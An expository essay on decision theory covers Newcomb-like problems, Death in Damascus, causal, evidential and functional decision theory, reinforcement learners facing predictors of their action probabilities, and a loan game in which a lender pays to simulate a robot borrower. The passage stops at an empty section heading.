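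Lu's last argument compares two penalty kicks, both against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. You have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads your movements as you run up, so the gadget stops him from knowing where the ball will go, and everyone should use it. In the second, as you step onto the pitch, he decides which way to dive and then closes his eyes. Lu hopes most people agree that the gadget is now useless, and thinks that Ahmed's case persuades people only because they confuse it with the first kick.

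But the second goalkeeper also saves 99% of penalties. If that figure applies to you, players who use the gadget score half the time and players who don't score 1% of the time. Anyone who would buy Ahmed's toss will accept the scar. The second kick has the same structure as Ahmed's problem, so it can't show that his intuition is mistaken. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if they can't randomize for free, and blames this on their situation.

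### Choosing an algorithm instead of an act

Levinstein and Soares agree with Ahmed about the coin. In their version your life is worth $1,000 and the toss costs $1, so CDT values the toss at $499 and at least one of the cities at $500 or more. They think CDT's mistake is to treat Death's location as unconnected with your choice just because you can't cause it.

Their alternative is functional decision theory (FDT), which tells you to think of yourself as running a decision algorithm and to ask what would happen if that algorithm gave each possible answer. A reliable prediction of you depends on the same algorithm. If your algorithm answered "Aleppo", Death would have predicted Aleppo, so that answer is worth nothing, and "Damascus" is worth nothing for the same reason. "Buy the toss" is worth $499. This reasoning applies even if Death uses a reliable appointment book instead of simulating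 you. When the only options are staying for free and travelling for $1, with no unpredictable coin, FDT recommends staying, because you die either way and staying saves the dollar.

EDT gives the same advice in all these cases, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects it because of a blackmail problem. You've heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter only if either there are no termites and you'll respond by paying $1,000, or there are termites and you won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it. But no algorithm you could be running would change whether there are termites, so FDT and CDT both recommend not paying.

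FDT is also incomplete, because it requires you to reason about an impossible case in which a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of how to do this, or of how closely a predictor's model has to resemble you before it counts as running your algorithm.

They also describe a case in which CDT can never recommend the best option. Besides Damascus and Aleppo, you can climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500, because you get to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. Surviving in either city is worth $1,000, and dying in one is worth nothing. Wherever Death is, at least one city beats Olympus, and both do if Death is on Olympus. CDT therefore recommends a city, where you die and get nothing, while FDT and EDT recommend Olympus.

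*Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't give the climber a way to randomize. If you can randomize, and Death knows only your probabilities and waits where you're most likely to be, you can do much better than $500. If you climb with a probability just over 1/3 and divide the rest equally between the two cities, Death goes to Olympus. You then survive in a city about two thirds of the time and meet him on the mountain the rest of the time, for an average of about $833.

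### Two boxes for a dollar each

An agent can't lose money in Newcomb's problem and can't opt out of Death in Damascus. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist could walk away with no loss but chooses to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you can buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. You both agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

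If you buy a box, there's a 75% chance that she predicted this and left it empty. Your average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. But a causal decision theorist thinks about the boxes as they already are. The seller can't have predicted that you'd buy both, so at least one box contains $3, and both do if she thought you'd buy neither. The probabilities that the two boxes are full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box is worth at least

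0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So CDT recommends buying a box for an expected gain of at least 50 cents, but buyers lose 25 cents on average. Once you've paid, you'll think your box is probably empty, as the seller does.

The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist still expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

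Choosing a box with a private fair coin turns the average loss into a gain. If the seller expects you to buy one box, only the other contains $3, and you pick it half the time. You pay $1 and get back $1.50 on average, so you gain 50 cents. If she expected you to buy nothing, she filled both boxes and you gain $2. The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. If you buy one box with probability c, where c is at least 1/2, and she predicts that box, you average 3(1 − c) − 1 dollars, which is a profit as long as c is below 2/3. At c = 0.75 you lose 25 cents on average, the same as any other buyer whose choice she predicts correctly 75% of the time.

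A seller can't predict a fair coin toss with 75% accuracy, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume at first that you have no unpredictable coin. They then ask whether having one would save CDT. They think it wouldn't, because standard CDT doesn't require you to use it. Under CDT, the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, so it's never better than the better box. When the boxes look equally good, CDT permits you to toss the coin, but it also permits you to pick the box that comes first in the alphabet, and a seller who knows you do this will leave that box empty. Adding a cent to one of the boxes may be enough to break the tie, and then CDT no longer permits the toss.

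Harper's version of CDT does require the coin, because buying each box with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable option. The extra cent changes this only slightly. If the seller's forecasts follow your own probabilities, you can ratify buying the box with the extra cent about 50.2% of the time. But if the seller fills neither box when she expects you to randomize, much as Nozick's predictor did, you have no ratifiable option. If you expect to toss, the boxes are empty and you shouldn't buy, but if you expect not to buy, both boxes are full and you should.

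Oesterheld and Conitzer reply to the objection that a true follower of CDT is always unpredictable. They point out that a computer program with no source of randomness is perfectly predictable to anyone who has its source code. It would be odd if such a program couldn't follow CDT at all.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Buyers sometimes win, but Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer you the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she says she'll cancel the offer if you pay her 20 cents.

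On Monday, a causal decision theorist treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict rather than a choice to make. They know that they'll buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so they pay 20 cents to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents. They have now lost money for certain, when they could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. The theory they use on Monday doesn't matter, since an evidential decision theorist who knew that they'd follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. Someone who knew that they'd toss a private coin on Tuesday would expect to gain 50 cents and would keep their money.

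*Frustration and Delay*, also by Ahmed, has a similar structure with larger sums. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already determined which one you'll end up taking. You can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A CDT agent turns down the $1,000. If the million is in the box that the scan ruled out, the agent sees choosing now as an even chance at the million, and choosing in five minutes as a mistake that the scan has already predicted.

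One possible repair is to follow the plan you'd have committed to on Monday if you could have. This avoids the Dutch book, since planning to buy nothing beats planning to pay 20 cents, but it doesn't help when the boxes are offered only once.

A more interesting repair drops the assumption that you have a single probability for each box being full. You could use two sets of probabilities, one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each option by the worse of its two expected values. Then either box looks like a loss, so you buy neither. You still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever probabilities you use. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't extend this to coins, but the rule also gives you a reason to toss one. If one box is full with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75, a fair toss between them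 has an expected profit of 50 cents, whichever box is which, so it beats buying either box outright or buying neither. Under the same rule, you should pay Ahmed's merchant, because each city is nearly worthless in its worse case and the toss is worth 5 − Δ in both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". That seems fair for predictable agents without a private coin. An agent with a private coin loses only if it doesn't use the coin, but standard CDT gives it no reason to do so, which was also Ahmed's complaint.

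### Wavering until the time runs out

Neal thinks that some of these problems can't arise without fantastic technology, because people who follow CDT will randomize whether or not they have a coin. His example is Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", in which you choose boxes and then bet on whether the predictor was right about you. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

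| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

In both columns, the fourth plan beats the first by $50 and the second beats the third by $50, so a causal decision theorist choosing among whole plans is left with the second and fourth. The fourth is better if the predictor expected you to one-box, and the second if it expected you to two-box. If the predictor is 80% accurate, leaning towards either plan makes the other look better, as with the two cities.

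Neal supposes that the rules forbid tossing coins and using mental tricks like adding up the digits of your phone number. You choose with a display that shows "1" or "2", the number of boxes you'll take, and a button that switches between them. A timer runs for ten hours, and a bell rings when ten minutes are left. You can't tell exactly when the time will run out, but whatever the display shows at that moment is your choice.

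Let p be your probability of ending up with one box, and q your probability that the predictor expected this. With accuracy R,

q = (2R − 1)·p + (1 − R)

which is the same straight line as the fill function of an imperfect predictor. Two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong is worth 200q − 25, and one-boxing with the same bet is worth 75. These are equal when q = 1/2, which happens when p = 1/2. If p rises above 1/2, two boxes look better and you switch the display to "2". This makes you think that you're less likely to end up with one box, so p falls, and soon you press the button again. You keep pressing it, and the display shows "1" about half the time. If the transparent box contained $20 and R were 0.8, the display would show "1" about a third of the time.

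From your point of view, the final choice is as random as a coin toss, although you never decided to randomize. Neal thinks it would be unreasonable to forbid this, because you're only applying CDT, one of the theories the problem is supposed to test.

If the predictor can't foresee when you'll press the button, your wavering means it's right about you only half the time, and you can't rationally believe that it's right 80% of the time. With $20 in the transparent box, q settles at 0.4, so the prediction can't be right more than 60% of the time. Neal shows that the problem is inconsistent in this way for any amount below $50. To be 80% accurate, the predictor would have to foresee exactly when you'll press the button, which depends on things like whether you're thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair. He thinks only a detailed simulation of you could do that.

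If the predictor simulates you in that much detail, you may be the simulation. Neal finds that the only ratifiable single plan is then to one-box and bet that the predictor was right. This plan is worth about $125, and no other plan can be worth more. EDT recommends it too.

A traveller in Damascus could waver in the same way and let the button determine the city. If Death hadn't simulated the last ten minutes in detail, half of these travellers would survive without paying a merchant. If he had, they would all die, and this time suspecting that they were the simulation wouldn't give them a better plan.

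## Learning agents whose environment responds to their policy

A reinforcement learning agent changes its odds by trial and error, whereas the person with Neal's button changes theirs by thinking about which act looks better. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat acts that earned high rewards. The usual theory assumes that the environment reacts only to what the agent does. An odds predictor also reacts to how likely the agent was to do it, which changes what the agent learns.

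Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), start with a company that tests careful driving by having each of its self-driving cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, picked at random. Other drivers don't know which days are which, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving will probably win the test, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the slower trips. But once the company sells a lot of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting them off. Trips then take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

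### Rewards that depend on the odds

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's state and act determine the probabilities of its next state and its reward. Bell and colleagues let both depend directly on the agent's policy as well, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. In their version of Newcomb's problem there is only one state, which the agent faces over and over. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. This is the proportional rule, F(p) = p, with smaller prizes. The average rewards are:

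- 10p for one-boxing
- 10p + 5 for two-boxing
- 5 + 5p for an agent that one-boxes with probability p

The last of these is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to one-box for certain.

Bell and colleagues deliberately chose a predictor that predicts the probabilities of the agent's actions rather than the action itself. If it predicted the action with a fixed accuracy, an ordinary Markov decision process would be enough to describe the problem. They think predicting probabilities is more realistic for AI, since a program's source code may reveal its probabilities but not its next action. They mostly assume that rewards change continuously with the policy, which is the case when the predictor estimates the probabilities by sampling.

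### Why the learner drifts to two-boxing

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each act. After each round, it moves its estimate for the act it took part of the way towards the reward it received. It then uses the estimates to set the probability of each act. A softmax learner makes this probability proportional to exp(estimate ÷ temperature). At a high temperature the acts are about equally likely, and as the temperature falls, the act with the highest estimate becomes more likely.

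Suppose a softmax learner starts at a very high temperature, so it one-boxes half the time. The opaque box is then full half the time, and two-boxing pays 10 on average while one-boxing pays 5. The learner therefore two-boxes more often as it cools. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, which lowers both estimates, but two-boxing still looks better by 5. If the learner cools slowly enough for its estimates to stay accurate, this is what happens:

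| Temperature | Odds of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 5.03 |

The learner earns less and less as it learns. It would have done better to keep choosing at random.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the learner eventually puts nearly all of its probability on the acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that gives probability only to acts that are best for an agent with that policy. For example, if the learner settled on one-boxing, its estimates would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, so it would start two-boxing. The result holds whether the learner stores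 its estimates in a table or a neural network, as long as they end up correct. If the rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but it may be a bad one, as it is here.

One way a learner can keep one-boxing despite the theorem is to stop exploring. If it never tries two-boxing again, it never finds out that doing so would give a reward of 15. Without endless exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the acts the learner keeps taking must be equally good, which is trivially true of a policy that always takes the same act.

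The other way is never to settle on one act. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries the other one. Let ε be 0.1, and let each estimate be the average of all past rewards for that act. When the learner is mostly one-boxing, its occasional two-boxing earns about 14, which raises its average for two-boxing until it switches. The box is then usually empty, so its average for two-boxing falls. Its average for one-boxing hardly moves because it rarely one-boxes, so it soon switches back. The two averages balance at about 8.8, when the learner spends about 83% of its time in the mostly one-boxing phase. It then earns 8.8 per round, compared with 5.5 for a learner that is stuck on two-boxing. Whether a learner keeps switching or gets stuck on two-boxing depends on its early estimates.

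An outcome predictor removes the difficulty. One-boxing would always pay 10 and two-boxing would always pay 5, so the learner would soon one-box. An agent that commits in advance to one-boxing with probability p averages 5 + 5p against either predictor. A learner that assigns values to acts ends up with 10 against the outcome predictor but can end up with 5 against the odds predictor.

### Problems in which the learner never settles

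In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the two cities. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't settle on that mix, because it always strongly favours one city. A softmax learner can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is easy to tell apart from the even choice that softmax makes at high temperatures. It is also the best policy, worth about 6.67. They tested many cooling speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each, and the learner reliably found this policy if it cooled slowly enough.

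Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three with equal probability. Near that policy, each act's reward includes a bonus that grows with the act's probability, so a learner that slightly favors one act moves further away from the even mix. They prove that a softmax learner that explores forever almost surely never settles on a policy.

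A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock is worth 0, because every game is a draw, and no policy does better. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is playing each move with equal probability, which averages −3. In five runs, the ε-greedy learner kept repeating this cycle, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues also think that slowly cooling softmax learners never settle in this game, but they haven't proved it.

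Even a learner that settles on a policy may settle on a suboptimal one. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. A learner playing against its own policy can settle on b, because b is the better act when the other player is choosing b.

### Learning which odds pay best

These learners choose a probability p of one-boxing but estimate the value of each act. A learner that estimated the value of each p instead could learn to one-box. For example, it could try eleven values of p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and record the average reward at each. It would find averages of 5 at p = 0, 7.5 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 1.

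This works only if the predictor responds to the setting the learner picked for that round. If it responds only to how often the learner one-boxes overall, lower settings will always look better, and the learner will drift to two-boxing as before.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, had already shown that an agent ends up following EDT if it faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and chooses whatever act was followed by high rewards in similar problems. The agent's records include the link between its act and the prediction, so it doesn't need to work out what an act would have caused. The Bell learner also does what has earned high rewards, but the payoffs it is trying to learn keep changing as its own action probabilities change.

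### Planning for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues also built an agent that chooses among odds. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and then judges each policy by the worst result any of them allows.

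In Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent calculated its average winnings for each value of p on a list, chose the best value and used it to sample an act. The predictor read p, and its accuracy varied from 0.5 to 1. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent two-boxed when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one-boxed when it was above, which is the best policy in each case. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2.

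However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one hypothesis, so its worst-case expected value equaled its ordinary expected value. Any agent that maximized V(p) would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues compared the agent with CDT and EDT only by argument. They accept that EDT also one-boxes, but they think it does so for the wrong reason.

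The worst-case rule would matter if the agent didn't know the accuracy, for example if it knew only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing guarantees $5 on average, because a predictor that guesses at random still fills the box half the time. Two-boxing guarantees only $1. Tossing a fair coin to decide guarantees $5.50 on average, because the box is then full half the time whatever the accuracy is. An infra-Bayesian agent would therefore toss the coin, but Aryal and colleagues didn't test this.

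They did test the worst-case rule on problems without a predictor. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities every round. Under the worst-case rule, the agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents they compared it with were each certain of one extreme case, which made them easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed cases equally likely would also pull the second lever.

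In another test, one lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever sometimes costs 1,000. The table shows how often catastrophes happened, and each agent's median regret, meaning how much less it could expect to earn than an agent that knew the true world:

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
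|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk. But when the world is mostly safe, it has about 100 times the regret of a well-informed Bayesian, because it keeps avoiding the better lever.

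### Regret without a private coin

Learning theorists often use a different kind of regret, which compares the agent's total reward with what it would have earned by taking the same act in every round. They commonly require the average regret per round to shrink to zero. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) explains why a predictable agent may be unable to meet this requirement.

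In a simplified version of the boxes for sale, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure option and 0 if it picks the gamble. Suppose a predictable agent takes the sure option in a fraction f of rounds. It earns f × 0.5 per round, because the gamble pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. Always taking the sure option would have earned 0.5 per round, and always gambling would have earned f, since the gamble's payoff in each round depends on what the agent actually chose. The regret per round is therefore the larger of 0.5 and f, minus f × 0.5, which is at least 0.25.

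A private coin solves this. If a separate run of the program with its own tosses determines the gamble's payoff, an agent that tosses a fair coin averages 0.5 from either option, so its regret is zero. But zero regret doesn't guarantee the highest reward, since an agent that takes the sure option 75% of the time averages 0.5625.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a Newcomb-like case in which minimizing regret also minimizes reward. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing is worth 0.25 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always two-boxes earns 0.25 and has no regret, because at p = 0 one-boxing would also have earned 0.25.

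They don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize to minimize regret, and their own theory doesn't require it. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. It must keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than it expects to earn, and it can keep rejecting one only if the rewards fall short of the promises. In the gamble above, the hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 0.5" can't be rejected indefinitely, because the reward always matches the promise. The agent therefore ends up taking the sure option nearly every time. It earns 0.5 per round without randomizing, although its regret stays high.

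These agents also learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The theorem behind this result requires an act that is guaranteed to pay a certain amount whenever the agent takes it. One-boxing meets this condition if the predictor always foresees the act. With an odds predictor, an agent that randomizes may one-box and find the box empty, so one-boxing no longer meets the condition.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can "almost always" randomize independently in practice. To predict such an agent's acts, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its pseudo-random number generator, and any random input it receives, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. They don't want to rely on this, because they can imagine agents with no independent source of randomness and think a theory of learning shouldn't depend on such cases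 being rare. The odds predictor in the Bell paper also depends on the difference between knowing a program's probabilities and knowing its next act.

### Policy gradients and large models

Bell and colleagues didn't study policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO. These methods directly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the standard formula for that direction leaves out any effect of the parameters on the environment because it assumes there is none.

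In the Bell version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 5 less than two-boxing at any probability p of one-boxing, so the standard formula gives a slope of −5 and training lowers p. But the true average reward is 5 + 5p, which has a slope of +5. The formula leaves out the effect of p on the contents of the box, which adds 10 to the slope.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) restore the missing terms in *Performative Policy Gradient*. Their setting is performative reinforcement learning, in which the environment changes in response to the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the field's two main goals. A *stable* policy is the best one in the environment it produces, a condition close to ratifiability. An *optimal* policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal.

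*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms repeatedly retrain the policy while treating the current environment as fixed, and so aim only for a stable policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent retrained this way would switch from one-boxing to two-boxing after one round and stay there.

Basu and colleagues' formula has two extra terms, one for the policy's effect on rewards and one for its effect on transitions. They compared their algorithm with two that look for stable policies, over 1,000 training steps and 20 runs each. Theirs reached an average value of about 18, while the most stable of the others stayed near 0. But using the formula requires knowing how the environment changes with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means knowing the slope of the fill function, which an ordinary learner doesn't observe. The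 test environment was also a simple gridworld, which Basu and colleagues say is the only benchmark available.

If the environment can change abruptly, there may be no stable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) lets the agent draw a policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. He proves that a simple learning algorithm always approaches a weaker, local kind of stability, in which no small change to the policy would raise the average reward if the environment didn't respond to the change. Full stability is sometimes unattainable even with these random mixtures. Neither kind of stability guarantees a good reward, since always two-boxing is stable in both senses.

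None of these experiments used a large language model. Developers often train such models with policy gradients, but the drift towards two-boxing occurs only if the training rewards depend on the model's probabilities, which they don't when a grader scores each answer on its own merits. The theorems also describe a learner that faces the same problem repeatedly, not a model that reads about Newcomb's problem and reasons about what to do.

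A direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on repeated Newcomb problems. For the first copy, the box would be full whenever its sampled answer was to one-box. For the second, a separate draw with the same odds of one-boxing would determine whether the box was full. Both copies would earn the same average reward at any given odds of one-boxing, but by the arithmetic above, standard policy-gradient training should push the first towards one-boxing and the second towards two-boxing.

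## A trust game in which a robot's mixed strategy can be read

The predictors so far have followed rules set by the story, without any question of what they gained by predicting or whether they would still do it if each prediction cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a predictor who has her own money at stake, and who has to pay to examine the agent and may decide not to.

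### The loan

Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, the investment makes a profit of $40,000, which Alice and Bob split. If it defects, it steals her money. She can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

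If Alice can't examine the robot, she walks out, because she knows Bob earns more from a robot that defects. This is the only outcome in Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to examine the robot first. In *pure-strategy simulation*, she learns which act the robot will take, including the result of any randomizing, so she is an outcome predictor. In *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns only the robot's probabilities, so she is an odds predictor. Either way, she then does whatever is best for her and breaks ties in Bob's favor.

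Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob's robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice wins every game. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that each move has a one-third chance, which doesn't help her.

But suppose Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper or one that always plays scissors. Alice can then learn the move from either kind of simulation, because the die has already landed when she looks. So if Alice can read only odds, it matters whether the robot randomizes or Bob does. Bob can also do both. If he sends the random robot 30% of the time and the rock robot 70% of the time, he plays rock 80% of the time overall, but the robot Alice reads will have either a one-third or a 100% chance of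 playing rock.

### Reading the act

With pure-strategy simulation, you might hope that Alice would always pay the fee and Bob would always send a cooperative robot, for payoffs of $18,000 and $20,000. But if Bob always cooperates, Alice can save the fee by trusting him blindly, and once she does that, Bob should send a robot that defects. They can settle on a mixture instead:

- Bob sends a defector 2% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of $2,000 in thefts, which is exactly the fee.
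- Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly 20% of the time. A defector then earns Bob 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000, which is exactly what a cooperative robot earns him.

Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000, so both do much better than with no deal.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, had already worked out this equilibrium for slightly different payoffs. They point out that Alice doesn't simulate more often when the fee falls. Her 80% depends only on Bob's payoffs, because it is the rate that keeps him indifferent. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still simulate 80% of the time, but Bob would defect 1% of the time instead of 2%. In the loan game, this holds for any fee below about $16,700.

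They also prove a general result about games in which both players would gain if Bob could publicly commit to an act. Leaving aside some games with ties, a low enough simulation fee always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The old equilibrium can survive, because if Bob is sure to defect, Alice has nothing to learn from a simulation and walks out without paying. The theory assumes that the robot Alice examines is the one she then deals with, and that it can't tell a simulation from the real game.

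### Reading only the odds

If Alice can learn only the robot's odds, this arrangement collapses. Let c be the probability that the robot cooperates. Trusting it is worth

20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100

thousand dollars to Alice. That is positive when c is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. (Kovařík and colleagues print 83.5%.)

Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. Alice won't walk out over a 1% chance of theft, so he could instead send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and he can lower the rate further. At 85%, Alice only just earns back her fee. But she has already paid the fee when she decides, so it shouldn't affect her choice, and she'll still trust a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time. That robot earns Bob an average of $33,333, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates.

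Bob has no reason to send a robot more cooperative than the 83.3% one. He does better with the 83.3% robot if Alice simulates or trusts blindly, and he gets nothing with either robot if she walks out. Alice gains nothing on average by trusting an 83.3% robot, and she walks out on anything worse, so simulating always leaves her $2,000 poorer. She therefore won't pay for it, and they again make no deal.

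This doesn't depend on Alice lending when she is indifferent. If she refused to lend at exactly 83.3%, Bob could send a robot that cooperates 83.4% of the time. Her average profit would then be $80, still far less than the fee. Even if simulation were free, only Bob would benefit from it.

### A threshold that Alice's interests set

Alice's best response is a threshold rule, and her threshold depends on what she stands to gain and lose. If the robot could steal only $50,000, her threshold would be 50/70, or about 71.4%. When an odds predictor filled a box only for people above some threshold, the rule was an assumption of the story, and the threshold could have been any number.

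Like an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, Bob chooses odds exactly at the threshold. His choice is also right under causal decision theory, because he picks the robot before Alice looks at it, so its odds cause her response. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps paying people who do this, while Alice stops lending. Kovařík and colleagues drew this contrast in 2023, noting that the predictor in discussions of Newcomb's problem is generally not strategic.

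Alice would do better if she could bind herself to a stipulated rule. Suppose she could commit to lending after a simulation only if the robot cooperates at least 90% of the time. Then there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends a 90% robot 98% of the time and a defector otherwise, and Alice simulates 72% of the time and otherwise lends without simulating. She averages $5,840 and he averages $28,000.

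The oath is hard to keep. If Alice has paid her fee and found an 84% robot, lending is worth $800 to her and walking out is worth nothing. Weber's version of the predictor had a similar credibility problem. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice always does what is best for her after a simulation.

### Committing to odds

Game theorists call a situation in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and then responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this example, with the leader's payoff first:

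| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If neither can commit, the leader plays Up, which is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If she can commit to Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. But she can do better by committing to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. He still prefers Right, because Down is slightly more likely, and she averages 2.49. By moving closer to an even split, she can get as near to 2.5 as she likes.

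Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy is different from tossing a coin to decide which act to commit to. If the leader tosses the coin first, the follower sees the result before responding, so the leader can't average more than 2. A robot that randomizes differs in the same way from Bob rolling a die at home.

The 83.3% robot is Bob's best commitment in the loan game. A Stackelberg follower always sees what the leader has committed to, but Alice has to pay to see Bob's commitment, and Bob doesn't know whether she will.

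Bob's best commitment is also fragile. If Alice misreads his 83.3% robot as an 83.2% robot, he gets nothing instead of $33,333. A safety margin would cost him only $800 per extra percentage point of cooperation. Bob's case is typical, according to *Pure or Unstable* (2026). If you draw the leader's payoffs at random, the best commitment is almost certain to be either a single act or a mixture that is unstable when the follower responds slightly differently.

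### Partial trust

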